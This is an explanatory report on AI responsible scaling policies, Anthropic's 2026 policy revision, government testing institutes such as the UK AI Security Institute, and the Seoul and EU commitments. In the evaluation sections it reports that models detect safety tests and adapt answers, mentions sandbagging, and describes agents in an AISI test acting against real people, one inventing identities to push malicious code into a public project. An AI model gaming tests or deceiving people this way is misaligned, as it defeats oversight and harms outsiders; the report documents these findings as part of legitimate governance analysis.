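Supporters thought that a conditional promise could unite people who expected disaster with people who thought the fears overblown, because development would stop if tests found a dangerous ability and continue otherwise. METR also hoped that the policies would give regulators tested practices to start from and experienced people to hire. It expected outsiders to seek higher standards than the companies had set for themselves.

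Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that campaigners for a general pause had no coherent policy to offer, while a scaling policy gave companies and governments something specific to adopt. He hoped for a policy under which a developer whose models might be able to seize control would have to stop scaling until it showed that it understood their inner workings well enough to call them safe.

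Some critics objected to the term "responsible scaling policy". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was one of them, and he also complained that people were confusing ARC Evals' ideal with Anthropic's policy, the only one that existed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted Habryka in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, suggested "Conditional Pause Commitments" as one alternative. The wording mattered because "responsible scaling" implies that scaling can be responsible, which many people who wanted a pause doubted.

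The larger worry was that a promise to stop later would become permission to continue now. Mowshowitz has since described the policies as a de facto compromise in which companies would pause if they could not meet the conditions, and in return people who feared the technology would accept continued development in the meantime. The policies also took effort away from other work. In the 2026 discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka recalled that he and others had wanted to tell policymakers in 2023 that progress was already too fast and that they should limit computing power. Instead, he estimated, roughly 60% of the safety community's talent and money went into evaluations and related commitments. Another participant thought this was overstated and pointed to technical research on misalignment.

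In its original post, which survives in *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Practices*, METR called these policies "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of catastrophe. After readers complained, METR edited the page on 26 October 2023 to state that voluntary commitments will not be enough and that the policies are no substitute for regulation. In a footnote, METR explains that readers had feared it would seem to prefer conditional pauses to an immediate global pause, even if the global pause were achievable.

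Karnofsky replied that he, too, would have the world pause if it were up to him. But he thought that many more people could agree to pause under stated conditions than to pause immediately, and that this agreement could then become regulation.

Both sides have been disappointed. Laws followed, as the supporters had hoped, but they mostly require companies to have a policy and publish it. Karnofsky concedes that no government has come close to requiring a pause under set conditions. He told Habryka that the politics had gone even worse for anyone who wanted to slow AI down immediately, and that he had seen almost no support for limits on the size of training runs. This only partly answers the critics, because political support depends in part on what experts ask for, and many experts were asking for scaling policies.

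### Version 3 and the end of the promise to pause

Anthropic revised its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. Version 2.0 replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue, each time, that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also lengthened the interval between routine tests from three months to six. Anthropic reported some small lapses under the first version, such as finishing one round of tests three days late and running some tests without basic methods of drawing out a model's ability.

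Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by describing itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. Anthropic changed the document's purpose in version 3.0, of February 2026. It removed that language and separated what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

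The biological thresholds show the difference between what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends for developers generally. For known kinds of weapon, Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections whatever other companies do. A second threshold covers new kinds of weapon. In the July 2026 wording, a model reaches it when it can replace the scarce experts, perhaps a few hundred worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models have security strong enough to stop even well-resourced attackers from causing catastrophic harm with stolen weights. Anthropic itself plans only to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers.

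Some promises now depend on what competitors do. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, but only while it believes its lead is significant. It will also delay if all its rivals at that level can show strong safety measures that Anthropic cannot yet match.

In exchange, Anthropic added a public roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments. It also added risk reports every three to six months, which include some models it uses only internally. An outside review is required only if a report covers a model that could dramatically speed up AI research and the published version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review since April 2026.

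#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason is competition. It argues that if a careful developer stops alone, careless ones will determine how fast the technology advances, and the careful one will lose the chance to do research on leading models. Anthropic adds that its thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had expected, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to implement some of the higher safeguards alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

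Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3, gives a further reason. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged the company to pause or slow down, at great cost. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think that Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove that pressure.

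This admission is important because it means the rule was distorting the evidence it relied on. But Anthropic could have kept the pause and given the judgement to somebody with less to lose. Karnofsky would probably object that a pause by one company was a bad idea whoever called it, so his case depends on the argument about competition after all.

#### Was it a broken promise?

Karnofsky calls the commitments Anthropic dropped "implied" and points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy. But in the first version, Anthropic stated explicitly, in bold type, that it would pause scaling or delay release whenever it could not comply with its safety procedures. It called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which it wrote for the British government.

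*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how the escape clause in Anthropic's scaling policy grew. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent catastrophe. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3, Anthropic instead begins with weaker commitments and strengthens them if others do or if it has a clear lead.

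Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. He quotes Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Mowshowitz also recalls that in 2023 Hubinger rebuked a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. Hubinger answers that he was describing where the lines were and never claimed they could not move. Mowshowitz and Habryka both think Anthropic was right to abandon a policy it was not going to follow, but they object that it gained trust by making the promise and should now lose some of that trust.

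They have the stronger argument. A company can make a commitment and keep the right to revise it, but readers could reasonably expect Anthropic to use that right only to adjust the details. A promise that a company can cancel once it becomes burdensome offers the public much less than a law would.

Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI disliked the change at first but then warmed to it. They had never thought a pause likely, and they value the risk reports, which no other frontier developer produces in this structured form. But they note that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and they fear that other companies will weaken their policies without adding anything in return.

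The change also matters for legislation. In Karnofsky's experience, officials care enormously about whether a safety practice is feasible without slowing the industry, and find it much easier to require what developers already do. If he is right, the rewrite removed the most demanding practice that a legislature could have copied. Karnofsky hopes officials will instead conclude that "We can't leave this up to the companies", as he writes in his post.

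## How tests for dangerous capabilities tied companies to government institutes

In 2023, the UK and the US each set up an institute to test AI models, so that officials would not have to leave safety up to the companies. The institutes gave governments some knowledge of their own. But governments came to depend on the companies they were checking, because neither institute could make a company hand over a model, and the companies had written most of the thresholds used to judge the test results.

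### From a threat to a verdict

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts when somebody picks a threat, such as criminals using AI to break into company networks. Each developer chooses the threats for its own safety framework. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says companies often write out a "kill chain", the sequence of steps an attacker must complete. It recommends that they also state what tools and skills they assume the attack requires. Government institutes choose their own threats, but the choices overlap. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, which are also standard categories in company frameworks. A danger that nobody has listed is unlikely to get a test. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

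Next, a developer, private evaluator or government builds a task to stand in for the threat and decides what counts as success. The security company Irregular has a suite called FrontierCyber, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack by itself.

The developer has the most control over access, since it decides who may test a model before release, when, and in which version. The version can affect the results. After AISI published its pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it received a newer version. AISI reports that this version did better and was the first to complete both of the cyber ranges AISI was then using.

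The tester then tries to draw out the model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation. A model that has an ability may still fail a test if the tester gives it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. Testers can correct those problems themselves, but commercial models also come with filters that block dangerous requests, and a tester who leaves the filters on learns little about the model itself. AISI can switch them off as a "trusted testing partner", according to its *Incident Report*, but it needs the developers' consent to have that status.

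The final step is to compare the test result with a threshold. Stelling and colleagues say a framework should ideally pair two measurements. For example, if a model scores above a set level on a hacking test, its safeguards must block a set share of hacking requests. Actual frameworks are much less precise. All twelve developers in that study scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Often the framework didn't make clear who made the final decision. An institute can publish its opinion, but the developer decides whether its model has crossed the threshold. In California that decision now has legal consequences, because state law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

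### How the institutes hired staff and got access

The British government set up a taskforce on frontier models in 2023 under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. The institute hired Jade Leung from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind for senior posts. Leung had earlier worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose researchers helped define frontier AI.

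The American institute began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In April 2024 the institute named Paul Christiano its head of AI safety. He had worked at OpenAI and later helped design responsible scaling policies.

The institutes probably had to hire experienced testers from the companies and the safety community, because hardly anyone else had tested frontier models. But as a result, someone who had helped devise the companies' policies went on to direct government work on the same dangers.

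In 2025 the UK body became the AI Security Institute (AISI), with what it calls a "more focused remit", and the US body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Access has been voluntary in both countries. In the UK, most developers were slow to give the access they had promised at Bletchley. The US institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

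The new agreements allow the government to test models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* adds that developers "may provide" models with reduced or removed safeguards. If that summary is accurate, developers still decide whether the government can test these more dangerous versions.

The public may learn little about what happens under such arrangements. On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. It did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without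 knowing the measures, an outsider can't tell whether a model did well or faced an easy test.

### The Zero Energy test

AISI publishes more, and its test of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, shows each step of the process in some detail.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI had planted a route through the network for models to find. It then built harder simulations. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no planted route.

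AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the security design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range as the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The network has separate zones for corporate systems, management, and research and development. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software runs on the machines.

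Each model started on a computer equipped for hacking, with a connection to the network but no login. AISI gave it the goal of taking control of the Windows systems in the research zone, with no hints about how to do so. To prove it had succeeded, the model had to recover the administrator's password hash, the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and a technical fault ended one more run. Its median was 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed in every run.

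Twelve runs is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 78%, the chance of twelve successes in a row would be only about 5% (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

The models also succeeded in a way AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about how the network's services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

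#### How far the result reaches

A real intruder would face obstacles that the models did not. Nobody was monitoring the network or responding to attacks, so the test can't show whether a model would escape notice. AISI had turned off some Windows protections, including one that guards login secrets, because they worked badly inside the simulation. The machines lacked the latest security updates. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A small network gives an attacker less to search but also fewer forgotten accounts and careless employees to exploit.

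The most serious problem was a misconfigured router, which let a model disguise its connections as traffic from inside the network and reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer machines. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a hardened network once they have a foothold, but weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. AISI plans to test these two abilities separately in the next version, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

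Other conditions probably held the models back, so AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". The models had no internet access, and better tools, a larger budget or a human guide might have helped them.

#### A company's category and a government's evidence

AISI also compared its results with OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, the top cybersecurity level in the company's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level when it can independently find and exploit previously unknown flaws across many well-defended systems, as Kovacs (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra had reached it, and gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November. On 1 December, AISI said its results supported the rating for both models.

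| Step | Who decided in the Zero Energy test |
|---|---|
| Choosing the threat | AISI, in consultation with the NCSC |
| Building the task | AISI and SpecterOps, with a design review by the NCSC |
| Giving access | OpenAI, which supplied GPT-6.2 Astra before release |
| Drawing out the model's ability | AISI, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off |
| Setting the threshold | OpenAI |
| Giving the rating | OpenAI, with AISI's later support |

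AISI's evidence is most relevant to one of OpenAI's criteria, which Thesis9 describes as the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal. AISI tested the models on a network that OpenAI had not designed, so the public no longer has to rely on the company's own claims about what the models can do. The NCSC also used the findings and told organisations to reassess their defences.

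But the words "many" and "well-defended" leave a lot to judgement, and different tests can support different conclusions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the Elite challenges. OpenAI wrote the definition of "Critical" and decided whether results like these met it. No legislature had set a limit on hacking ability.

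OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, and that the company then launched it with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) dates the testing to 10–13 November, a few days before launch. The test may have influenced the release, but OpenAI had already rated the previous Astra model "Critical" and may have planned the safeguards anyway. There is clearer evidence that a company influenced a government body, which reported its findings in a category the company had invented.

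The case also doesn't show how independent AISI would be in a dispute, because AISI and the company agreed. It would be a much harder test of the arrangement if a company rated its model below a threshold despite AISI's evidence. AISI could publish its disagreement, but it could not change the rating.

### Ability, safety and models that suspect a test

Zero Energy measured what the models could do without their safeguards. The risk to the public also depends on how well those safeguards work. In its own tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

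This is a large improvement, but a high refusal rate doesn't by itself make a product safe, because an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance that at least one got through (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers high-risk, so this isn't an estimate of the actual danger.

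In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that evaluation is not enough even when testers do it well. Tests miss how attackers adapt and how harm spreads between organisations, and companies have few plans for acting together if prevention fails. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file in advance how they would respond to specified scenarios. Other organisations could then see which test results would trigger a response from a developer and what that response would be.

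Tests are also less reliable when models can detect them. OpenAI says its newer models often can, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). They may then tailor their answers to what the tester seems to want. Unrealistic data or odd responses from simulated tools can reveal that a scenario is a test.

This weakens some kinds of evidence much more than others. A model can behave well in a test of honesty because it suspects it is being watched. It can also hide an ability by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. But a model can't fake the skill needed to break into Zero Energy. Success in a test of ability is therefore fairly solid evidence, but failure is ambiguous, even without deception. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. This ambiguity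 is a problem for scaling policies, which let a developer carry on when its tests find nothing dangerous.

Evaluators can respond by making tests more realistic, but this can put people outside the test at risk, as an accident at AISI showed in July 2026. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. It had given the models open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, to match the conditions of a capable human attacker. AISI counted 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations, across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

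In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to press a volunteer to approve the code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but admits that it was only narrowly avoided in several cases. Faulty test instructions contributed to the misbehavior by leading agents in a number of runs to believe that they could not solve the task within its intended limits. Agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

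AISI still can't say with certainty when the agents understood that their targets were real. If they thought the exercise was fictional, the episode is weaker evidence of how they would treat people they knew were real.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October. By then it had tightened its controls on internet access and begun to monitor tests as they ran, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. Zero Energy ran without internet access, which protected outsiders but also removed a resource that a real attacker would have.

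### Dependence on access and ways to reduce it

An evaluator that needs a company's permission for its next test has a reason to be lenient. Neither case here shows any sign that AISI was lenient. It named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in its account of the July incident, and it backed OpenAI's most serious rating. But OpenAI had assigned that rating itself, and AISI disclosed the incident partly to explain its own mistakes, so we can't tell from these cases what AISI would do with a finding that a developer badly wanted to keep quiet.

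The group of people who can check this work is also small. AISI said it intended to have METR, which helped design the first scaling policies, independently review the July incident. SpecterOps sells ready-made cyber ranges for testing AI, and prints AISI's thanks on its sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*. Developers are potential customers. The same few organisations repeatedly appear as designers, contractors and reviewers, though this does not discredit the tests.

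Testers' independence from political influence matters too, alongside their independence from companies. In November 2026 staff at the US centre, by then renamed, were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, and the arrangement raised concerns about its independence. A government could press its testers to help a favoured company or embarrass a disfavoured one.

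Evaluators defend close cooperation mainly on the grounds that it gives them information they couldn't otherwise get. AISI argues that it needs permissive conditions to find the limits of what a model can do, and ordinary customers can't switch off a developer's filters. Chris Fall, CAISI's director, says that agreements with more companies help the centre "scale our work in the public interest". The need for information is a good argument for access, but a less convincing one for letting the companies set the terms.

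Most proposals for reform concern evidence that other people can check. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which had contributors from Chinese institutes, technology companies and SaferAI, reviewed 24 countries. It found most weaker on technical evaluation and verification than on setting up institutions. It recommends coordinating model tests so the results are comparable and open to review, and tracking whether developers keep their safety commitments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) likewise objects to accepting important AI outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

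To produce checkable evidence, the institutes would need firmer terms of access. Mythos Preview improved between versions, which is a reason to require developers to supply the version they intend to release and to allow new tests when it changes. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days before launch and published its results two weeks after. A minimum testing period and a right to publish before release would give customers and officials the findings while they could still affect the decision to release. Companies could agree to these terms voluntarily, but without a legal duty to allow testing, they could also refuse.

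## From company pledges to the Seoul commitments and the EU code

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a frontier model for testing and to fine developers that break the EU's rules. Those rules developed from three voluntary texts from 2023 and 2024, and officials reused a good deal of wording from one text to the next.

### Pledges at the White House, Bletchley and Seoul

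The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the eight commitments that seven US companies made in July 2023. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers, a practice called red-teaming. They also promised to share information about risks, protect their model weights, reward outsiders who found flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, publish their models' abilities and limits, study harms such as bias, and apply AI to problems such as cancer.

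None of the commitments named a level of danger at which a company would stop. Those about particular models covered only models more powerful than any yet released, so GPT-4 was exempt. The companies meant to keep the promises until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House widened the scope to any model stronger than the company's own previous best, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

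The British government came closer to a scaling policy. Before the Bletchley summit of 1–2 November 2023, it asked leading companies to publish their safety policies in nine areas. They did so on 27 October, the same day the government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what a good policy might contain. Six of the nine areas came from the July pledges, and the government suggested two more, monitoring misuse and auditing training data. The remaining area was responsible capability scaling, which METR and Anthropic had set out a month earlier.

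The guide suggested that companies tell the government when a model reached a risk threshold, and again before releasing it. It also suggested that they give outside evaluators enough time and a version of the model without safeguards. But the government stressed that it was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies", and it left companies to judge which practices applied to them.

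At the Seoul summit, which the UK and South Korea hosted on 21–22 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies included Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) quotes many of those involved. Anna Makanju of OpenAI said the commitments would promote practices like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Beth Barnes of METR welcomed them as "red lines", and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought they would help lay the foundation for national regulation.

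*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the governments probably negotiated the text with AI firms in the weeks before the summit. If so, some companies influenced the text twice, first by writing the policies it resembled and then by negotiating its wording.

### One requirement in four texts

The EU's version is the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The table follows one requirement, to set thresholds and act on them, through all four texts.

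| Text | Threshold | What the developer does if a model crosses it | Government's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | None | Nothing specified | Receives information that companies "work toward" sharing |
| UK *Emerging processes*, October 2023 | A level of risk, tied to "specific, testable observations" | Applies safeguards chosen in advance, and prepares to pause if they are not in place | Advises on thresholds; hears when a model meets one and again before release |
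| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The point at which a severe risk becomes "intolerable" | Follows a process for going ahead only if the remaining risk is below the threshold; in the extreme, does not develop or deploy the model | Gives input on thresholds "as appropriate" |
| EU code, July 2025 | "Measurable" tiers based on capabilities, including one the model has not reached | Goes ahead only if the risk is "acceptable"; otherwise adds safeguards, restricts or withdraws the model as necessary, and assesses it again | Receives the full framework, and a report on each model before release |

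The duty to stop became firmer. The British guide asked companies only to prepare for a pause. At Seoul they promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not bring its risk below the threshold. Signatories of the EU code must find the risk acceptable before they proceed with developing, releasing or using a model, and they must allow a safety margin for mistakes in their tests. Anthropic's first policy had a similar buffer, which the British guide had also recommended.

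In all three texts that have thresholds, the developer sets them and judges whether its model has crossed one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defends this part of the EU code, arguing that companies must fix their limits in advance and so can't relax them when a release is due. This does constrain companies, but the code also lets them update their frameworks if they record how and why, and show the new version to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, within five business days. Anthropic loosened one of its security standards in the same month it first had to meet it. A company that signed the code could still try to do the same, but it would have to justify the change to the AI Office.

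Other wording became weaker or disappeared. The British guide called for thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met one. The Seoul text requires only that it "should be possible to assess" whether a threshold has been breached, without specifying by whom. The second draft of the EU code called for companies to put their risk tiers on "a fixed and comparable scale" where possible, as *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* records. The final measure on risk tiers has no such wording, so the public still can't readily compare one company's "critical" tier with another's.

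The Seoul commitments also gave less attention to discrimination. In July 2023 the companies had promised to test for bias, report on fairness, and study how to avoid discrimination and protect privacy. The Seoul text repeats all eight White House pledges, often word for word, but never mentions bias, fairness, discrimination or privacy. Its red-teaming pledge covers "severe and novel threats", and its research pledge mentions only "societal risks". The promise to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights" is unchanged. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, nevertheless used the Seoul announcement to praise the growing attention to misinformation and bias.

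Companies already had an interest in protecting their weights, which are valuable property. But the narrower wording also suits a safety community worried mainly about catastrophe, and governments had called the summits to discuss severe risks. The text alone doesn't show who removed the words.

### How the EU wrote its code

The EU's AI Act sets out the duties of developers of the most advanced models in fairly general terms, and the code gives them a detailed way to comply. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. ActuIA's *The European Commission Releases the Final Version of the Code* counts 13 of them, with contributions from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including developers, small companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. One working group covered transparency and copyright. Three others covered risk assessment, technical safeguards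 and company governance, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and their work became the safety chapter. Developers also had their own workshops.

The final code followed nine months of work and three drafts. It was due in May 2025 but came out in July, while technology companies were pressing the Commission to delay enforcement of the whole Act, as IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reported. The Commission refused at the time.

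#### The charge of dilution

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues charge that each stage of drafting weakened the code until protections for human rights became optional. The final text partly supports this charge. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For any other kind of harm, including violations of rights, a company must work through a list and decide for itself whether its model poses a systemic risk. If it decides the model does not, it doesn't have to do anything further.

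The chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter defended it in a statement published with the code. They acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. One legal constraint helps explain the narrow list. In the chairs' reading, the Act's definition of systemic risk covers dangers specific to the most capable models, which excludes discrimination by automated systems. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that the Act's computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. They urged the Commission to change the threshold or let developers contest it.

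*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, defends the chapter's structure. Each detailed measure serves a general commitment to keep risk acceptable, so a company gains little by satisfying one measure on paper while the overall danger remains. This works only if the AI Office can and will dispute a company's idea of "acceptable". The chairs evidently worried about that, since they asked for 100 staff in the Office's AI safety unit and pay high enough to compete for technical experts.

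The chapter is strongest on outside testing. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable model and to a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories can't normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The British guide had suggested access without safeguards, but the Seoul text left it out. A company can avoid the requirement if its model counts as no more dangerous than one already assessed, but the drafters still asked for more than the companies had promised at Seoul.

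METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), published that August, is a free template for companies, based mainly on the EU code and secondarily on METR's own comparison of company policies. An older version had followed the code's third draft. The code resembled the first scaling policies, and METR was now turning it back into text for companies. The template shows that a rule changed what an evaluator wrote, as the co-production reading would predict, but it doesn't show that any company adopted the wording.

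### Who signed, and what the Commission can enforce

Companies that broke the White House pledges risked only public embarrassment. The Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that some of the pledges called for outside oversight but didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The Seoul commitments added a deadline and were made before an audience of governments, but they still carried no penalty.

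The EU code is also voluntary, but the AI Act it supports is legally binding. For companies that sign, the European Commission focuses on whether they follow the code. The Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* promised signatories more predictability and less paperwork. Companies that don't sign must prove in some other way that they comply with the Act.

Twenty-six companies were among the first to sign the EU code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By February 2026 there were 29 signatories, including Anthropic, and the AI Office had set up a taskforce to help them apply the code consistently, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). Meta refused to sign, though it still has to obey the AI Act. Its chief global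 affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect a year later. It can now request information, test a model, require safeguards, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The AI Office describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first tool of choice in the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and reserves the formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. This approach may fix problems quickly, but it means that much of the enforcement will take place in private.

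The EU has delayed other parts of the Act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the rules for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring and public benefits, will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Protections for people whose benefits depend on automated decisions will therefore take effect later than the rules for frontier models. A ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent will start earlier, on 2 December 2026.

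### How well companies kept their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the White House pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for each of the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024, when Apple joined. They used evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of that year.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of 16 companies | 54% |
| Highest, OpenAI | 83% |
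| Lowest, Apple | 13% |
| Average on protecting model weights | 17% |

Eleven companies scored zero on protecting weights. These figures measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Companies have good reason to keep their security arrangements quiet, and apart from the pledge on public reporting, they had not promised to publish evidence. Some signatories also barely develop models. The scores could also overstate the pledges' effect, because a company could have scored well for things it would have done without any pledge. Wang and colleagues conclude that future commitments should specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them.

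FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* found that shortly before President Trump returned to office, only some of the 16 companies that had made the commitments explicitly said they would keep them.

The main Seoul promise is easier to check because it requires companies to publish a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists published frameworks from twelve of the twenty companies that had signed by 2025, ten from the original sixteen and two from the four that joined later. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

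The Seoul commitments asked companies to publish a framework, set thresholds and give conditions for halting development. By METR's count, only eight of the twelve published frameworks gave such conditions, and nine set capability thresholds. Fewer than half of the twenty signatories had therefore done what the text asked on thresholds or on halting, though it allowed companies to define thresholds by something other than capability.

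In February 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to pause unilaterally, which is also hard to reconcile with its Seoul pledge not to develop a model whose risks it can't control. But the UK government's text let signatories change their approach if they publicly explained why, and Anthropic did. Signatories could therefore abandon the most demanding part of the pledge without clearly breaking it.

### Similar frameworks in China

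Chinese developers made comparable promises soon after Seoul. Zhang and colleagues report that 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance in December 2024. The companies pledged to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. An update in July 2025 extended the commitments to cover the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies joined.

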